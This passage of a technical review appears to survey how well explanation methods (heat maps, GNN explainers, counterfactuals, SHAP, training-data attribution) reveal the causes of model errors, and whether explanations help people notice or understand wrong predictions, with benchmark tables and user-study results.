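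LIME, a black-box method, had a clear lead on irregular segments but almost none on rectangles. Segment size may explain the difference. LIME scores each segment as a whole, so large segments tend to rank highly, and they also contain more of the alteration. Hoedt and colleagues scored the gradient-based methods by their average value per pixel, which doesn't favor large segments. When all segments are the same size, LIME's scoring no longer has this advantage.

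The low percentages also exaggerate the explainers' failure on images. Choosing the three segments with the largest alterations did no better than most of the explainers, which suggests that many of these errors had causes spread over more than three segments. The test with confined alterations is stronger evidence against the explainers, because every explainer missed the alteration in most cases when it was in a single segment.

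### What the alteration test leaves out

An accurate explainer can fail this test, because the part of an image that changed need not be the part that contributes most to the wrong label. Suppose a model has to choose between "cat" and "dog", and each part of a photograph of a dog adds to or subtracts from the lead of "cat":

| Part | Original photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Face | −2 | −2 |
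| Sofa | +3 | +3 |
| Legs | −2 | +1 |
| Lead of "cat" | −1 | +2 |

Only the legs have changed, and that change causes the error. But if an explainer blanks out one part of the altered photograph at a time, the sofa has the largest effect. Removing it brings the lead to −1, so the model correctly outputs "dog", whereas the error remains when the legs are removed because the lead is still positive, at +1.

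The explainer has correctly identified why the model prefers "cat" when missing parts are blank, but the test is whether it can identify why the model's answer changed from the original photograph to the altered one. Integrated gradients could do this with the original photograph as its baseline, since it gives no credit to pixels that are the same in both images. Hoedt and colleagues used a black image instead.

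These results still matter to developers, who usually have only the misclassified input and no original to compare it with. But the results do not show how often the explanations were wrong about the model and how often they were answers to a different question. Repeating the test with the original as the baseline would help separate the two cases.

### Edges added to misclassified nodes

*BAGEL* includes a planted-cause test for graphs. The test takes nodes that a network has misclassified, connects each one to ten training nodes that share its true label, and retrains the network on the altered graph. The added edges are called decoys. If the retrained network classifies a node correctly, the decoys are presumably the reason, so an explanation should include them.

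The decoys were effective. On the Cora citation graph, a graph convolutional network (GCN) corrected 79 of its 88 errors, and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, corrected 85 of 86. On CiteSeer, the GCN corrected 229 of 329 errors and the GAT corrected 301 of 311.

The table shows what share of the decoys each method included among its 20 highest-ranked nodes:

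| Method | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Saliency | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The neighbourhoods contained about 100 nodes on average, so 20 nodes chosen at random would include about a fifth of the decoys. GNNExplainer did far better than chance. PGM-Explainer, a black-box method that fits a simple probabilistic model to altered inputs, was close to chance in one column. On CiteSeer, the gradient-based methods did much worse than chance with the GCN but well with the GAT.

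GNNExplainer had an advantage because the planted causes were edges and it weights each edge, while the gradient-based methods scored the nodes' features. The comparison therefore supports using an explainer that scores the kind of input suspected of causing the error, but it can't show that GNNExplainer is more faithful in general.

Zorro, a black-box method from Funke, Khosla and colleagues' *ZORRO* (2021), also did well. It adds nodes and features to an explanation until the network usually gives the same label when the rest of the input has random values. With the GCN, it found 80% of the decoys on Cora and 59% on CiteSeer, but its explanations were larger, at 45 and 36 nodes.

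BAGEL's test has two weaknesses. First, retraining alone can change a prediction, so a corrected label does not prove that the network used the decoys. Experimenters could settle this by removing one node's decoys from the retrained network and checking whether the error returns. Second, the test explains predictions that have become correct rather than errors. Experimenters could instead cause errors by connecting correctly classified nodes to training nodes from another class, then explain the resulting mistakes.

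A method may also find a planted structure without relying on what the network has learned. Funke and colleagues tested explainers on synthetic graphs containing house-shaped structures. After one round of training, when the network's weights were still almost random, about 94% of the nodes that saliency selected belonged to the marked house. After 2,000 rounds, the figure was 87%. Zorro's figure, with its lower threshold, rose from 0 to 94%, as one would expect from an explainer that depends on what the network has learned.

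### A network with known rules

Experimenters can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the network themselves. *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers* (Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson, 2025) uses a small graph network with hand-written weights that make each node adopt the majority label of its neighbours. *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers* (Monti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar approach to test feature-based explanations.

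With two classes, a node starts as (1, 0) if it belongs to class A, (0, 1) if it belongs to class B and (0, 0) if its label is unknown. The first layer computes

H_v = max(0, Σ_u X_u W), where W has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

and the sum covers the neighbours u of node v. If two neighbours belong to A and one to B, their sum is (2, 1). Multiplying by W gives (1, −1), and replacing the negative value with 0 gives (1, 0), so the node becomes an A. A second layer repeats the vote with the neighbours' new labels.

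In the benchmark, a set of edges is an "important subgraph" if removing all of it reduces the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or below, but removing only part of it does not. An edge is important if it belongs to at least one such set.

For example, suppose a biology paper cites three physics papers and one biology paper, and a single majority vote among them labels it physics. Removing one physics link leaves a majority of two to one, so the label stays the same. Removing any two physics links gives a tie. All three physics links therefore count as important, and the biology link does not. This definition captures redundant evidence that removing one link at a time would miss, and it explains the wrong label "physics" without using the true label.

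Nerini and colleagues prove that in a two-layer network, the important edges include every path from a node that starts with the predicted label, if each intermediate node also adopts that label. They could therefore mark the correct edges without searching every possible set.

They tested samples of 100 nodes from three citation graphs, after giving 80% of the nodes their true labels. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if every important edge ranks above every unimportant one:

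| Graph | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.1 | 99.5 | 91.3 | 99.4 |
| PubMed | 99.1 | 98.8 | 95.3 | 98.9 |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 95.3 | 92.1 | 65.7 | 97.5 |

Every method except deconvolution found nearly all the important edges on the two smaller graphs, but they did less well on OGBN-ArXiv, which is larger and denser. These scores are much better than GNNExplainer's in the 2026 comparison by Nerini and colleagues, where its edge rankings for node classification were barely better than random. The two studies used different networks and scores, and the 2025 benchmark also trained each GNNExplainer mask for 10,000 steps because more training improved the results.

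One common mistake was crediting evidence that never reached the node being explained. Suppose that node is linked to a chemistry paper, which is linked to a physics paper. If the chemistry paper's other neighbours outvote the physics paper, the chemistry paper passes on "chemistry", and the link between the two papers has no influence on a final label of "physics". Explainers often highlighted that link anyway.

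Nerini and colleagues corrected this with a simple rule. If an explainer gives the last edge on a path a low score, the rule also lowers the scores of the edges leading to it. On OGBN-ArXiv, this raised deconvolution from 65.7 to 96.2 and integrated gradients from 92.1 to 96.9.

The explainers' accuracy also depended partly on the scale of the network's weights. On dense graphs, deconvolution and LRP gave many edges scores too close to zero to rank reliably. Multiplying the weights by a constant below 1 improved the rankings without changing any of the network's labels.

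The benchmark provides little evidence on whether access to the model's internals helps. All four methods in the table use gradients or pass scores back through the layers. SubgraphX, which uses only the model's outputs, was much slower and gave worse results, so Nerini and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. They suggest that it did worse because it selects nodes and then returns all the edges between them. That has more to do with the form of its explanations than with its lack of access to the internals. They did not test saliency.

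They also do not report correct and wrong predictions separately, although their definition would allow it. Errors might well be harder to explain. In a citation graph, this network makes most of its mistakes where neighbours have different labels. There, an explainer can also attribute the prediction to evidence that another node outweighed.

### Errors without a planted cause

Causes of error that researchers plant tend to be simpler than natural ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models, but warns that current tests may not generalize to real situations. Some researchers have instead used explanations to look for patterns in a model's ordinary errors.

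Funke and colleagues used Zorro to study errors on PubMed, a citation graph with three classes. Networks usually do well on such graphs when a paper's neighbours share its label. For each paper, the researchers calculated two numbers from the neighbours that Zorro had selected. True homophily is the share of those neighbours with the same true label as the paper, and predicted homophily is the share with the same predicted label.

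Some misclassified papers had a true homophily close to 1 but a low predicted homophily. Nearly all of such a paper's influential neighbours shared its true class, but the network had mostly given them a different label from the one it gave the paper. Funke and colleagues suggest that the paper's features may have pointed to a different class from its links, as could happen if it used words typical of another subject.

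For two of the four networks, both numbers were high for other misclassified papers. The network had relied on neighbours that did belong with the paper, but it had given the whole group the wrong label. Removing the links to these neighbours would not address the problem, so a developer would have to find out why the network mislabelled the group.

The two patterns suggest different fixes, which a list of highlighted nodes alone would not show. But the evidence comes from plotted distributions, without counts of each kind of error, and Funke and colleagues did not test the suggested causes. They could have replaced a paper's features with those of a typical paper in its class and checked whether the predicted label changed.

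GNNLens, a visual tool that Jin, Wang and colleagues presented in 2020, helps users find the source of errors by showing a graph network's predictions next to those of two simpler models, one that uses only the nodes' features and one that uses only the links. If the model with only features classifies a node correctly and the graph network does not, the links are a likely source of the mistake. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the models are trained separately and may use the same features differently.

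### Which causes do explanations reveal?

| Cause of the error | What the tests found | Methods that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Visible background or tag | Usually highlighted, but often also when the model ignored it | No consistent winner |
| Background blur | Hard to detect even when known | None |
| Small alteration to a sound or image | Often missed | LIME on irregular image segments |
| A few decisive edges | Often found, judging by corrected errors | GNNExplainer, then Zorro |
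| Votes in a simple graph network | Mostly found | GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and LRP |
| Wrong training labels | Little visible difference | None |
| Damaged higher layers | Visible only by comparison with an undamaged model | Methods that depend on those layers |
| Unfamiliar input | Maps could look normal | None |

Explanations were best at finding the cause of an error when the cause was in the input and had the same form as the explanation, such as an important edge for a method that ranks edges. They were worst when the cause was in the training data or the input was unlike anything the model had learned. A developer who suspects a bad label should therefore search the training data, even if the heat map looks reasonable.

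Methods with access to the model's internals were not consistently better than those without it. LIME, a black-box method, matched or beat the gradient-based methods on most of the altered images, and Zorro found most of the decoy edges without using gradients. But GNNExplainer, which trains its mask with gradients, found more of the decoys than Zorro did, and in smaller explanations. PGM-Explainer, another black-box method, found few.

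The planted-cause tests also don't support a special role for saliency. Amara and colleagues found that saliency was the only method able to explain the model on wrong predictions, but in BAGEL it identified far fewer decoys than GNNExplainer with both the GCN and the GAT. Both results can be true, because BAGEL tests explanations of errors after the network has corrected them.

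## Do explanations help people deal with wrong predictions?

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a husky in snow as a wolf. Someone who sees an explanation of that prediction might notice that the label is wrong, understand that the snow caused the mistake, or predict that the model will also mislabel the next husky in snow. Developers, who usually have the correct labels, mainly need to understand errors, while people using a finished model first have to notice them.

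### Understanding a mistake

The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from the husky example in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on 20 biased photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

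They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". At first, 10 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow or background.

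This is a large change, but the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students may have thought of the snow because they had more time or because the researchers asked again. The students also never saw an ordinary classifier, so explanations might have lowered their trust in a good one too. The cue was easy to recognise, since snow is visible and has a name. Ribeiro and colleagues did not ask the students to predict the labels of new photographs.

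In another of their experiments, people without machine-learning training improved a faulty text classifier. It distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism partly by using names and message headers that would be useless elsewhere. Participants looked at LIME's explanations and marked words that should not matter, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Its accuracy on a separate set of web pages started at 57.3% and was much higher after three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work per classifier. Again, no comparison group chose words to delete without seeing explanations.

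### Rejecting a faulty model

As part of their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

The testers firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the type of heat map. They also rejected a model whose top layer had random weights, and one tested on breeds that weren't in its training data. But they mostly based these decisions on the predicted labels, which they could see were wrong, and rarely on the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about.

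Testers were less certain about a model that relied on backgrounds. With saliency or SmoothGrad, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most testers said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model. Such a model can give the correct label whenever the usual background is present, so testers may have had less warning from its labels.

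In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger study with 200 people, including a control group that saw only the model's predictions. They warned some participants that the model might rely on a misleading signal. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale:

| Participants saw | Ordinary model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Ordinary model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
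| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (tests for chosen concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the signal.

The results without a warning are slightly more encouraging. Participants shown SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than the ordinary model, while the control group's median was 4 for both. But one point is a small difference, and among participants who were warned, the control group's median was one point higher for the faulty model than for the ordinary one.

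### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether people could use explanations to recognise individual errors. They recruited 50 people for each study and hid the names of the classes, so participants had to judge from the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction and decided whether it was correct. In the others, they saw explanations for four classes and chose either the true class or the one the model had predicted. These are the results for Grad-CAM on photographs of birds:

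| Response | Model right | Model wrong | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 50% |
| Chose the true class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 25% |
| Chose the model's predicted class | 69.2% | 53.6% | 25% |

Participants believed about two thirds of the wrong predictions and only slightly more of the correct ones. If half the predictions had been wrong, they would have judged 52.6% of all predictions correctly, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Of three models designed to be interpretable, two did somewhat better on this measure (59.0% and 59.8%) and one did slightly worse (51.6%). Participants still believed between 53.6% and 62.8% of these models' wrong predictions about birds.

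When the model was wrong, participants identified its prediction about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but did no better than chance at identifying the true class. This is what a model-focused explanation should produce. The heat maps contained some information about which class the model preferred, but participants could not use it to determine whether the model was right.

People also accept wrong answers that come without any explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's suggestions for 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted 77.0% of the correct suggestions and 61.0% of the wrong ones. To measure what explanations add, researchers therefore need a comparison group that sees only the model's answer.

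In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 participants to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as words LIME highlighted in a review or, for the LSAT, a short written argument.

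Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. When the AI was wrong, explanations of its chosen answer lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and the LSAT, but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews by themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

The harm barely changed overall accuracy on beer reviews, which was 89% with the AI's confidence alone and 88% with LIME's explanations. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. Pooling correct and wrong predictions can therefore hide an effect on people, just as it can hide one in fidelity scores.

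### Newer models and written explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the same split with newer models in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, revised their answers after seeing the AI's, and revised them again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either an occlusion heat map or a few sentences written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

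Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but adding the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. The students' confidence nevertheless rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten puzzles each, and the AI was wrong on four of them. They measured how often students recovered from these errors by rejecting the AI's answer and finding the right one. Students recovered from 16.2% of the errors when they saw written explanations and 37.5% when they instead saw the probability the AI gave each option. Each group had only 80 chances to recover, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

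The results were very different for 80 students who answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made students more likely to agree with correct answers and to correct wrong ones, so explanations can increase agreement without increasing over-reliance. Students still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

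Students answered 55.5% of all the questions correctly with the expert explanations, which came from Bansal and colleagues' study. They answered 48.5% correctly with the AI's answer alone, 47.0% with probabilities and 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's explanations.

Written arguments may suit the LSAT because a student can check each step against the text of the question. A heat map of a visual puzzle shows which areas affected the output, but the student still has to work out the rule. Cohen and colleagues point out that the tasks, models and explanations all differed, so the experiments cannot isolate the reason.

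The explanations could help in this way without being faithful, because a student can spot a bad argument for an answer even if ChatGPT-5 reached that answer some other way.

### Predicting what the model will do

To anticipate a model's errors, people have to predict its output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be for people to do this. They showed 200 people jagged curves of 200 points, each with a peak or a valley 30 points wide. A simulated AI assigned class A to curves with a peak and class B to curves with a valley. Random bumps of similar size made the peak or valley hard to find without help.

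A heat map marked the location. For one group, it was correct apart from some added noise. For the others, the researchers moved the highlighted area so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for another 20 without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
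|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% correctness, the highlighted area was only about nine points out of place, yet accuracy was close to guessing. Reducing correctness to 55% made no meaningful difference. The experiment was inconclusive about whether reducing correctness from 100% to 85% lowered accuracy.

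Participants' scores varied widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others stayed near 50%. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Only 12 of the 23 best predictors described the rule correctly, so some people could predict the AI without being able to explain it. However, patterns in a curve are difficult to describe, and some participants may have understood more than they wrote.

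People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group with 55% correctness, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing.

The simulated AI never made a mistake, so a correct heat map marked both what the AI used and what determined the true class. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would recognise a bad rule. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's correctness separately in future work. For example, the AI could choose class A whenever a curve ended higher than it began, and the heat map could accurately mark the two ends. Participants who knew the true rule could then try to predict which curves the AI would get wrong.

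This experiment would be especially relevant if explanations of errors are less accurate than explanations of correct predictions, as the lower scores in GraphFramEx might suggest. People could then lose the ability to predict the model's behavior when they most need it. But fidelity and overlap measure different things, so the 70% level in this experiment can't be used as a minimum fidelity score.

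### Should explanations make a bad model easier to accept?

Amara and colleagues recommend saliency for explaining a model's wrong predictions partly because it could give users "an easier acceptance of bad models", but they did not test this. In the husky experiment, trust in the model fell after the students saw the explanations. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, testers who saw saliency maps also rated the model that relied on backgrounds two points below the ordinary one. That study had no group without maps, so the maps may not have caused the difference.

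Other results suggest that explanations can increase acceptance without good reason. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones, even though the explanations had barely helped participants recognise errors. A difference of 10.9 points means 109 more errors in every 1,000 predictions.

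Accepting a model can be reasonable when an explanation shows where the model is safe to use. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of photographs overall, including 95% of those without snow but only 35% of those with snow, which make up a quarter of the total. If an explanation reveals this problem and the user sends the snowy photographs to a person who is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises to about 94%. The user can then reasonably accept the model for the other photographs.

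This works only if the explanation is correct. If it attributed the errors to the animal's pose, which was unrelated to them, and the user checked a quarter of the photographs on that basis, accuracy would rise only to 82.5%. If the user felt reassured and changed nothing, accuracy would stay at 80%. The user should therefore compare the model's accuracy on labelled photographs with and without snow before accepting it. Amara and colleagues warn against relying on a single explanation method when deciding whether to trust a model.

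The user also has to recognise the risky cases in advance. That is easy with snow but much harder with a faint blur or a combination of many weak links in a graph. If the user cannot tell which predictions are affected, understanding past errors does not make the next prediction safer to accept.

An explanation should usually help people challenge a wrong prediction that affects them, rather than accept it. If a fraud detector blocks an honest buyer because of a link to a suspicious account, a faithful explanation gives the buyer something specific to challenge. An explanation that persuaded the buyer to accept the decision would leave the mistake in place.

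## Which other kinds of explanation suit an error better?

A heat map can show that a model used the snow in a photograph of a husky, but not how the snow led to the label "wolf". The user has to work out the rule that connects the two. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used SHAP to study the mistakes of language models trained to detect phishing. SHAP scored the words in each message, but an analyst still had to infer the faulty rule from typical failures, such as giving too much weight to corporate jargon.

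Other kinds of explanation include the error in the calculation. They compare the wrong label with the right one, look for a change that corrects the prediction, divide the error among the features, trace it to training examples, or find conditions that many errors share.

### Comparing the wrong answer with the right one

Contrastive attribution explains why a model scored the predicted class higher than the true class, so it gives no weight to evidence that supports both equally, like the husky's fur. A language model selects each next token (a word or piece of a word) from a set of candidates, so the same method can compare the wrong token with the correct one.

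*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied this approach to language models' failures on realistic benchmarks. In one maths problem, the model's preference came almost entirely from internal biases, especially the marker that begins every input, and very little from the reasoning steps in the prompt. The paper concludes that a built-in inclination suppressed those steps, not that the model misread them. A heat map of the prompt would have missed this. However, the marker is the same in every prompt, so it cannot by itself explain why the model failed on this problem. Comparing this case with similar problems that the model solved would show whether the pattern is specific to errors.

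*Tokengeist* (2026) traces text written by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) back to earlier parts of a conversation. The result depends on which text the user wants to explain. To study this, the researchers replaced 19 wrong values with corrected ones and repeated the tracing on the same conversations.

Suppose a user asks for a flight on 4 May, later changes the date to 6 May, and the agent still books 4 May. Tracing "4 May" should lead to the first message, and tracing "6 May" to the second. Together, the traces suggest that the agent followed an outdated instruction, one of the recurring errors the paper describes.

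Contrastive attribution needs the correct class to compare with the predicted one. A user who doesn't know the correct class could compare the prediction with the runner-up instead. That would work for the husky, but if the correct class ranked below second, the explanation would contrast two wrong classes.

### Finding a change that corrects the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would give a different output. In the husky example, "wolf" leads "husky" by 3·snow − 1.5·muzzle, which equals 1.5. Reducing the snow by slightly more than half would make the model output "husky".

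For photographs, changing individual pixels rarely gives a reason that people can understand. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a method called CCE that changes concepts instead:

1. The user chooses a set of concepts and collects example images with and without each one. Abid and colleagues defined 170 concepts for natural images, such as snow, stripes and blurriness, and usually used 100 images of each kind.
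2. For each concept, a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of images in one of the network's last layers. This gives a direction cᵢ that represents adding the concept.
3. For a misclassified image x with true label y, CCE finds the concept weights wᵢ that minimise

−log P(y | b(x) + Σ wᵢcᵢ) + α Σ|wᵢ| + β√(Σwᵢ²)

Here b(x) is the network's internal representation of the image. The first term favours changes that make the true label more likely, and the other two favour small changes to few concepts. CCE also cannot add a concept the image already has or remove one it lacks. A large positive weight means that adding the concept would help correct the mistake.

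To test CCE, Abid and colleagues planted misleading cues in 20 models that recognised five kinds of animal. In one model's training data, for example, every dog appeared with snow. They then looked at errors on images without the cue and counted how often each method ranked it among the top three concepts:

| Method | Planted cue in the top three |
|---|---|
| CCE | 95% |
| CCE, testing one concept at a time | 91% |
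| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| CCE on a model without a planted cue | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |

Something missing from the image caused these errors. A heat map could not have marked the missing snow, but CCE can show that adding snow would correct the prediction.

CCE also rarely named the cue for the ordinary model, whereas heat maps often highlighted hospital tags that a model didn't use. But the ordinary model probably classified many of the test images correctly, so the 4% doesn't show how often CCE would wrongly name the cue when a mistake had another cause.

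Abid and colleagues also examined a model that identified skin conditions with only 20% accuracy. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin tones but 24 of dark skin. CCE ranked dark skin among the three concepts most harmful to a correct prediction in 23 of 24 misclassified images of dark skin with this condition. The obvious remedy is to collect more images of the condition on dark skin.

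In another test, a model trained on frontal chest X-rays misclassified 150 X-rays taken from the side. CCE scored the side view as the most harmful concept in all 150. That is plausible, but a similar test on side views that the model classified correctly would have strengthened the evidence.

CCE can only return concepts that the user has supplied. When Abid and colleagues removed the planted cue from the list of concepts, CCE returned related ones, which could give the user a hint about the cue. They did not test whether people understood the explanations.

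### Why the smallest change can mislead

The smallest change that corrects a prediction may have nothing to do with the original cause. Suppose the husky model also responds strongly to a faint noise pattern:

lead of "wolf" = 3·snow − 1.5·muzzle + 50·noise

The photograph contains none of the noise pattern, so the pattern contributed nothing to the error. But changing its amount from 0 to −0.04 lowers the lead from 1.5 to −0.5 and corrects the label. This change is much smaller than removing half the snow, so a search for the smallest change would return the noise.

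*Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence* (Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compared counterfactual explainers for graph networks with adversarial attacks, which only try to change the output. On the graph with 80 attached houses, the Nettack attack changed more predictions than two explainers did when each could delete only a few edges. Changing a label with few deletions is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the reason for the label. On a molecular dataset, where the task was to classify whole graphs, the explainer did better than the attack.

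Restricting the search to realistic changes can help. *MUSE-Explainer* (Hilaire, Karystinaios and Widmer, 2025) explains a graph network that detects cadences, the chord patterns that end musical phrases. It can add or remove a note, or change a note's pitch, starting time or length. The user supplies the desired label, which for an error would be the true one.

On five Mozart pieces, the method changed the network's prediction from "cadence" to "no cadence" in 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on the settings, but made the reverse change in only 8% to 32%. Most notes do not mark a cadence, so the network rarely predicts one. If the network missed a real cadence, the method would probably fail to find an explanation. The same could happen with missed frauds, which are also rare. Some successful changes were hard to interpret, because an added note can affect the harmony in several ways.

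### Dividing the error among the features

SHAP usually divides a model's output among the input features, even when the output is wrong. For example, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) divides the gap between the model's expected output and its actual prediction among the words of misclassified abstracts. This calculation doesn't use the true label.

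Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, instead divided the model's loss, a measure of how far a prediction is from the truth. The difference is easiest to see with squared error, (f(x) − y)², and a model that adds up its features' contributions. If feature i contributes φᵢ to the prediction f(x), and φ₀ is the prediction from a single baseline, the feature's share of the change in squared error is

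ψᵢ = φᵢ × (f(x) + φ₀ − 2y)

The true value y appears only in the share of the error. Suppose a hospital's model starts from 100 minutes for an operation, adds 30 because of the room and 10 because of the patient's age, and predicts 140 minutes:

| | Room | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the prediction | +30 | +10 | +40 |
| Contribution to squared error if the operation takes 160 minutes | −2,400 | −800 | −3,200 |
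| Contribution to squared error if it takes 90 minutes | +1,800 | +600 | +2,400 |

The room adds 30 minutes to the prediction in both cases, but it reduces the error in one and increases it in the other.

In this simple case, the features keep the same ranking by size. Dividing the loss among them therefore adds little for someone who already knows whether a single prediction was too high or too low. It is more useful across many predictions, where it shows whether a feature usually helps or harms accuracy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that this works because a feature's average share of the individual losses equals its share of the average loss.

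The shortcut in the formula fails when features interact or the method averages over several baselines. Lundberg and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that calculates the values for tree-based models directly, one baseline at a time.

They tested it on records of 147,000 hospital procedures, training a model on the first year and applying it to the next three. Two thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The problem wasn't visible in the model's overall loss because these rooms accounted for few procedures. But the room 6 feature's contribution to the loss clearly changed from negative to positive, meaning the feature had begun to harm accuracy.

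The method also revealed problems the researchers had not planted. One was a temporary fault that left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. Another was that new equipment and staffing had made a heart procedure quicker, so a feature that once improved the predictions gradually made them worse.

Loss attribution can mislead in individual cases because it also divides error due to chance among the features. If an unforeseeable complication lengthens an operation, every feature that raised the prediction appears to have reduced the error, although none of them predicted the complication. Averaging over many operations reduces this problem.

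It also shares the weaknesses of Shapley values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models for which SHAP assigns importance to irrelevant features or none to relevant ones.

### Tracing an error to training examples

Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that led a model to a mistake. The most direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how much the loss on the misclassified input changes. If the loss falls, the example contributed to the error. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take far too much compute, so practical methods estimate the influence.

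Krishnan and Wu (2017) presented an early debugging tool of this kind in *PALM*. They pointed out that every training example often contributes something to a prediction, so their tool summarises how responsible different examples are. Training images also explained why the sheep in the earlier example was labelled as a dog.

Tracing an error to the training examples that influenced it can reveal wrong labels, which heat maps mostly failed to show. But an influential example may be correctly labeled. Suppose a simple model labels a photograph by a vote among the three most similar training photographs, and a husky gets two votes for "wolf" and one for "husky". One "wolf" vote comes from a real wolf and the other from a mislabeled husky. Both contributed equally to the mistake, so the developer has to look at the photographs to find the wrong label, and correcting it changes the model's answer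 to "husky".

Redundancy can also hide the training examples that caused an error. If a model learned the wrong association from 20 mislabelled huskies, removing any one of them might make no difference. Each would then appear harmless, even though removing all 20 would correct the error.

### Finding rules that many errors share

*Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) explains groups of errors instead of single ones. Its method, MMD, uses the true labels to mark each of a model's predictions as correct or wrong, then searches for simple conditions under which errors are common.

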